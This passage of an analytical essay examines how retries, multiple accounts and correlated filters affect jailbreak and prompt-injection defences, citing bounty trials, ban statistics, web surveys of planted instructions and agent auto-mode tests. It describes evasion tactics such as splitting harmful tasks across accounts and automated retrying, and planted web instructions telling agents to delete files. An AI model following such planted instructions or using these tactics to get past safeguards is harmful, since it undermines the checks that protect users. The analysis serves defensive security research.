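The evidence about the resulting defences is weaker. Each copy faced only 40 tasks, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

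The distinction between attempts and techniques still matters for the arithmetic. Suppose an attacker makes 7,000 attempts using only 20 techniques, each technique has a 1% chance of working on the target, and rewording never changes the result. The attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, but using k = 7,000 in the formula gives practically 100%. Similarly, a tester who sees all 7,000 attempts fail might calculate a 95% upper bound on p of 0.04%. But the test covered only 20 techniques, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new one works is 14%.

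Rewording does sometimes change the result, as the best-of-N experiments showed, so the effective number of attempts lies somewhere between 20 and 7,000. Removing duplicates by comparing text isn't enough to determine that number. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from the contest data but still found a cluster of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all written by one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

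PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives its attacking program an extra reward for successes that its known techniques don't explain. They used the resulting attacks, along with a different training method, to harden small open models. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks.

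## What is known about retries against deployed services

Researchers who run an attack log every attempt. Companies that run public services also have logs, but they mostly publish the number of accounts they closed. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026 update).

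These totals don't separate the reasons for a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists both repeated usage policy violations and opening an account from an unsupported location, so someone who signed up from the wrong country counts the same as someone who sent a thousand jailbreak attempts. The nearly eightfold rise in half a year may reflect more abuse, or just more users and better detection.

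Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the 398,000 that users appealed, compared with about 3% a year earlier. The reversals amount to 0.4% of all bans, but few banned users appealed, so the true share of mistakes could be higher.

OpenAI's case studies describe some banned users who came back. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two more clusters. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes accounts connected to a Philippine marketing company that used ChatGPT to write political comments in bulk. OpenAI believes the same people "tried several times to return" after the ban, but it doesn't say how many times. In October 2025, OpenAI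 described a returning influence operation, probably Russian, and noted that more of the groups it bans seem to use several AI models. If those models belong to different companies, no single company can count all of a group's attempts.

But most of these groups had little need for jailbreaks. A chatbot will write a ten-word comment praising a president for anyone who asks, and OpenAI banned the groups' accounts for how they used the comments. The cases show that some people keep trying to get accounts, but not that they keep trying after a refusal.

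### Twenty thousand accounts at once

The best public evidence on how many accounts one actor can get concerns a different kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers of AI model access supplied many of the accounts and replaced them when Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

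A jailbreaker with 20,000 accounts could overcome strong detection. If each account has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success before the provider closes it, and the provider treats each account separately, the chance of at least one success is 86%.

Anthropic linked accounts that shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times, and it traced some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. A provider that links accounts can close many at once, so 20,000 accounts may give an attacker far fewer than 20,000 independent tries. Still, the largest campaign, MiniMax's, involved over 13 million exchanges, although Anthropic detected it while it was still running.

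The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but that average is a poor guide to how long a jailbreaker's account would last. A request for help with a nerve agent is likely to set off a classifier immediately, while a request to analyse some data looks innocent on its own.

Anthropic has since made replacement accounts harder to get in some cases. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that users whose activity looks fraudulent or abusive may have to provide a government ID and a live selfie. The requirement applied to a small number of cases at the time.

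### Breaking the classifiers in public

Organised trials record effort better, because the organisers count the attempts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. In the first, 183 people together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one strategy that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. None succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000.

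The second trial was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic's main figures for the effort are 339 people, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. These include only people who passed at least one question. The totals for everyone who tried are 13,960 users, over 800,000 chats and more than 10,000 hours. Finding the universal jailbreak therefore took about 3,700 hours or over 10,000, depending on who counts as a serious attacker.

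The results of the two trials are compatible. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the first trial therefore didn't show that its classifiers were stronger than the ones that failed in public.

In a separate automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded with the classifiers on, down from 86% without them. This rate is much higher than one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats because each prompt had to get only one harmful answer. An attacker who needs a single answer therefore has a much easier task than the hours spent in the trial suggest.

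The public trial also made retrying unusually easy. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but says that in normal use it could update them and investigate users who repeatedly set them off. The 339 participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and Anthropic doesn't say how many an ordinary user could have had before losing access.

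### What later versions changed

The original system checked requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to disguise both so that neither looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the request check with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. A later version reduced computation by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first screen is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

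Paid testers attacked each version. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, as measured by the grading rubric.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Queries per serious jailbreak | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
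| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row rests on a single event. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be nearly half. The testers also faced different models, and some questions and rewards changed between rounds.

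Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but more capable experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore shows only what its own participants could do.

Total hours can also overstate how long an attack takes the person who succeeds. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, but the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The four complete jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. A skilled attacker may need only about a week, even if most people who spend that long fail.

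The final version also raises fewer false alarms, which makes it easier to act on repeated flags. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic during a month of testing, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Even at 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors are independent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added computation is roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

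The number of attempts behind the best-known bypass of 2026 isn't public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it doesn't give the number of attempts.

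That number would matter under the severity scale that Anthropic proposes in the same post. A jailbreak scores lower for "ease of weaponization" if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and higher if it works on the first or second try. The scale could underrate a jailbreak that works 1% of the time if the retrying is automated, because a program can send a hundred retries with almost no human effort. Anthropic also opened a bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, but the jailbreaks researchers submit don't by themselves show how many attempts failed first.

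### Recognising an attack from its queries

A provider can detect attacks by examining failed attempts together. In 2019, Chen and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to do this for attacks on image classifiers. The closest earlier system, PRADA, used query history to detect model copying. Two standard, undisguised attacks triggered Chen and colleagues' detector an average of 288 and 6,377 times per success, compared with 97 for their best disguised attack.

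They also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection completely. Suppose the attacker knows in advance which query will trigger the detector and always waits for the stored queries to expire before sending it. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the provider keeps each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with harmless images, but at the prices of the time this would raise the cost of one altered image from about $20 to $1,500. Storing the records would cost the provider at most 14 cents per user per month.

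The detector can't flag anyone before it has stored about 50 queries. *Blacklight* (2020) reports catching attacks sooner, often after a handful of the thousands of queries they would have needed. But attackers adapted to these systems too, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that the defenses could still be defeated.

Detecting attacks by looking for similar queries is difficult partly because honest users also send similar images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* derives upper limits on how many attacks this kind of detector can catch without too many false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tries to improve the trade-off by also tracking how the classifier's confidence changes from query to query. On sequences that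 mix honest and malicious queries, it reports slightly better detection and a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for the earlier detectors it tested.

Jailbreak attempts probably give such detectors less evidence. An image attack usually needs thousands of nearly identical queries, while a jailbreaker may succeed after a few dozen that share a goal but little wording. Recent work on language models therefore compares the purposes of requests. *TwinGate* (2026) addresses attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions that the provider can't trace to one user. It checks each new request against past requests from all users. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares eight defences in the same situation, including TwinGate, and focuses on their limits.

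Repeated attempts at a single forbidden request should be easier to link than the pieces of a divided task, because they resemble each other more. Results on a research dataset don't establish how well linking works on a commercial service, with millions of honest users and attackers who know about the method.

### Instructions planted on the web

Researchers can look for indirect prompt injection by searching public web pages for planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed about 12,000 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. The phrase search would miss injections that avoid the usual wording.

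Most of the instructions weren't attempts to steal anything. In the Common Crawl sample, about 81% came from the website operators themselves. Many operators wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot, and the most common instruction was a request for random numbers. About 1,500 instructions were meant to improve someone's reputation. Only 220 came from people commenting on other people's sites.

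The planted instructions were also repetitive. There were thousands of them, but 54 templates account for 95%. Khodayari and colleagues tested planted instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Google also searched Common Crawl and had its Gemini model, then people, check the matches. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data, most of them crude. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many cases there were, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

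Two of the cases were meant to do damage. One page told AI agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. The other sent agents to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their time. Google doesn't say how many agents read either page, so the number of attempts is unknown.

The surveys as a whole also count instructions waiting to be read, not attempts. An attempt happens only when an agent reads an instruction, so one page may produce no attempts or 300, depending on how many agents visit it.

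Email is harder to survey because outsiders can't search private inboxes. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as a changing threat that a company can't solve with a one-time fix, but that description doesn't include a rate. The roughly 6,000 emails sent to Irarrázaval's assistant are a rare case with a known total, but he had invited them.

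### How long does an attacker's account last?

Failed attempts are hard to count even for a company with complete logs, because models also refuse some honest users. When an agent ignores a planted instruction, it finishes the user's task, and the user and the attacker may never learn that there was an attempt. Successes are also hard to count, because an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a company that finds one may not want to publish details before fixing it.

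The public record answers some questions the experiments left open. It shows that determined actors can get thousands of accounts, that banned users return, and that companies sometimes link related accounts. The chance that an attempt gets the attacker's account closed, d, has not been measured.

A company could estimate an attacker's chance of success before an account is closed from the average number of attempts an account lasts. In the earlier model of a race between success and closure, that average is 1/(p + d), and the attacker's chance of success is p/(p + d), which is p times the average. If p is 0.1%, an account that lasts 20 attempts on average gives the attacker a 2% chance, and one that lasts 200 gives a 20% chance. The published ban totals include neither p nor the average number of attempts.

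A company could measure how many attempts an attacker gets per account by giving testers ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who enforce its rules, and counting the attempts each tester makes before losing the account. This would work better than averaging over banned accounts, which leaves out the accounts that last longest, the ones the company never catches.

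## Whether a low success rate is still worth having

People who accept the arithmetic of retries still disagree about whether a defence that stops 99% of attacks is worth much. The dispute is mostly about prompt injection, because developers there can either train an agent to resist malicious instructions or restrict it so that following them does little harm.

Willison wants the restriction, though people often tell him that a 99% fix is worthwhile because no security fix works every time. In June 2025, he replied that SQL injection does have a complete fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. Developers sometimes forget to use one, but correcting the mistake restores complete protection, which a filter that misses 1% of attacks never provides.

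In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, Willison warns against agents that combine three things: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. He recommends removing one of the three, usually the last. An assistant that can't send anything to an outsider may still follow instructions in a malicious email, but the attacker doesn't get the data, however many emails they send.

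David C gives similar advice but frames it as managing risk. He expects that language models will always be open to manipulation, so he wants ordinary software to limit what they can do. For example, he likes the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

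### The case for managing the odds

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compares it to online scams. OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive by finding new ones first and training its browser agent against them. Eventually, it wants people to trust the agent as they would a careful colleague. Employers let people handle money even though they make mistakes, and banks accept a small chance that a thief with a stolen card will guess the PIN.

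The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, because companies can train people to recognise scams, while only OpenAI can fix its agent. The comparison is also weak because an email that fools one assistant may fool every assistant running the same model, whereas a scam that fools one employee may not fool the next.

In practice the two sides overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting the damage when manipulation succeeds, much as a shop's software caps the refunds a customer service worker can give. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences but uses both, because no one can yet reliably detect every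 injection. The two sides still disagree about which actions need a guarantee.

### The same rate, two losses

One way to decide is to estimate the expected loss:

attempts × p × damage per success.

Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 customers' assistants, and p is 1%.

| | Spam reaches the inbox | Irreversible bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 10 | 10 |
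| Damage per success | $0.05 of someone's time | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.50 | $200,000 |
| Highest p that keeps the loss to $100 | 100% | 0.0005% |

The spam defence could fail every time and still meet the $100 target, but the transfer defence could fail only once in 200,000 attempts. By the rule of three, testers would need about 600,000 independent attempts without a successful attack to show that its failure rate was that low.

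Being able to reverse transfers reduces the damage from successful attacks. If the bank could recover nine out of ten transfers, the expected loss would drop to $20,000, the same improvement as cutting p tenfold. A cap would also reduce the damage. If the assistant could send each new recipient no more than $100 in total, and each attack used one recipient, the expected loss would be $1,000.

The formula assumes that every success does new damage. If the attacker sends all 1,000 emails to one customer with $20,000 in the bank, the expected number of successes is still ten, but the money can be stolen only once. The expected loss is then $20,000 times the chance of at least one success, or almost exactly $20,000. The average loss per customer also doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. In the original example it is $200, but ten customers lose $20,000 each and the rest lose nothing. A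 bank could absorb those losses more easily than the customers.

Attackers also decide how many attempts to make, and an attempt is profitable if the success rate p times the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. With $20,000 at stake, an attempt is worth up to $200 to the attacker at p = 1% and up to $2 at p = 0.01%. An email costs far less than either, so even reducing p a hundredfold wouldn't make the attack unprofitable. If each attempt also cost the attacker a $5 account, the same reduction would make it unprofitable. Lower success rates therefore deter attackers much more when the defender also detects attempts and closes accounts.

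In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff reports that filters didn't discourage people in live attack contests, even when getting through took longer. But contestants came to break the filters and had no accounts to lose, so their persistence is weak evidence of how criminals would respond. Schulhoff, who founded the contest platform HackAPrompt, also argues that most companies have little to fear from these attacks. If a company's chatbot has no tools or private data, a user who manipulates it gains nothing they couldn't get from the underlying model elsewhere.

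### What strict limits cost

A strict limit also blocks useful work. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ordinary ChatGPT users. It restricts the network requests that an injection could use to send data to an attacker, though an injection could still distort ChatGPT's answer. Willison welcomed it because the restriction doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it only for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

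For coding agents, the usual strict limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability.

Some tasks need the very combination that a strict limit would forbid. In Schulhoff's example, a user asks an assistant to forward the day's operational emails to a chief of staff, so it has to read strangers' messages and also send email. The developer could allow only that one recipient, but it is often hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. (Schulhoff presented this as a flaw in CaMeL, a design for secure agents, but has since said that the attack he described doesn't work against it.)

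Requiring a person to approve each action is a strict limit only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is probably the best evidence for using defenses that only reduce the chance of a successful attack, because the realistic alternative for many users is clicking "approve" without reading.

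Developers also make mistakes when they set strict limits. Willison has collected cases in which a list of permitted addresses included an expired domain that outsiders could register, or a public service through which they could receive stolen data. Such a limit resembles the all-or-nothing system. If there is a 5% chance that it has a gap the attacker can find, the attacker has a 5% chance of success, however many times they try. By comparison, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a filter that misses 1% of them is almost certain to succeed at least once. But if the limit does have a gap, the attack may work every time until someone closes it.

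Most jailbreaks have no comparable limit. When a user asks for weapons instructions, the answer is what causes harm, so there is no separate action to block. A provider that wants to keep the model available can only lower the per-attempt success rate, detect attempts and make accounts harder to replace.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Developers can also combine several imperfect defences, an approach known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if each layer is meant to be enough on its own, harm requires all of them to fail. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks together miss 0.01% (1% × 1%), which raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success from 69 to 6,932.

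Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks, and half of each filter's misses are the same attacks, written in a language neither filter can process. If their other misses are independent, the two filters together miss just over 0.5% of attacks, about fifty times as many as they would if all their misses were independent. An attacker who discovers the language gets through every time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input:

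p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The table applies it to two filters that each miss 1%.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both filters | Attempts for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 6,932 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 636 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 137 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |

Even a small correlation between two filters' misses removes most of the expected gain from adding the second filter. The second filter still helps unless it misses everything the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the attack success rate roughly in half.

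*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safety checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a judge with a different kind of check therefore reduced misses much more than adding a second judge.

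Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed about 20% fewer actions, but none of the additional actions it caught had been missed by any group of three judges. The fixed rules also missed 52.9% of one outside set of actions, even though nobody in this study was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could probably evade them more often.

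In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of those. The testers would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Layers can also add false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on small, old open models. Based on separate measurements of each safeguard, the stack should have refused 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. How well a layer worked depended on the attack. One classifier cut the success rate of an automated attack on Vicuna 7B from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget still succeeded 19% of the time.

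### Did the 2026 results settle the dispute?

Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded about a third as often against Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, as against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, and 3.7% without it.

Schneier (2026) was more cautious in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writing that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In October 2025, Willison (2025) had quoted an article by Schneier and Barath Raghavan arguing that the problem might be unsolvable in today's language models. The new results made Schneier more optimistic about practical defenses, but not about a complete solution. A commenter on his post questioned whether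 anyone had proved that prevention is impossible, and suggested that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text.

In August, Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.4%. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, and if all ten attempts in a scenario always had the same outcome, the bound would be about 4%. Even at 0.4%, the expected loss in the bank transfer example would be about $80,000. The true rate may be much lower, but it can't be established from this test.

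In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action. He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for its coding agent, but wanted more independent confirmation. Meanwhile, he planned to keep looking for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

Later that month, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger warned about the small samples. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, and Willison (2026) agreed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto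 Mode*. Willison later accepted a correction that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed instructions planted by the attacker.

Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the 0 out of 720. A good result against one set of attacks didn't carry over to a new kind, as also happened with the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The 2026 improvement may make an agent worth using without strict limits on tasks where it could do little damage, but a low success rate for known attacks is not enough when a task could cause an irreversible loss, because the attacker may use a new one.

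Anthropic also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. Such reviews may work better than routine approvals, since Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.
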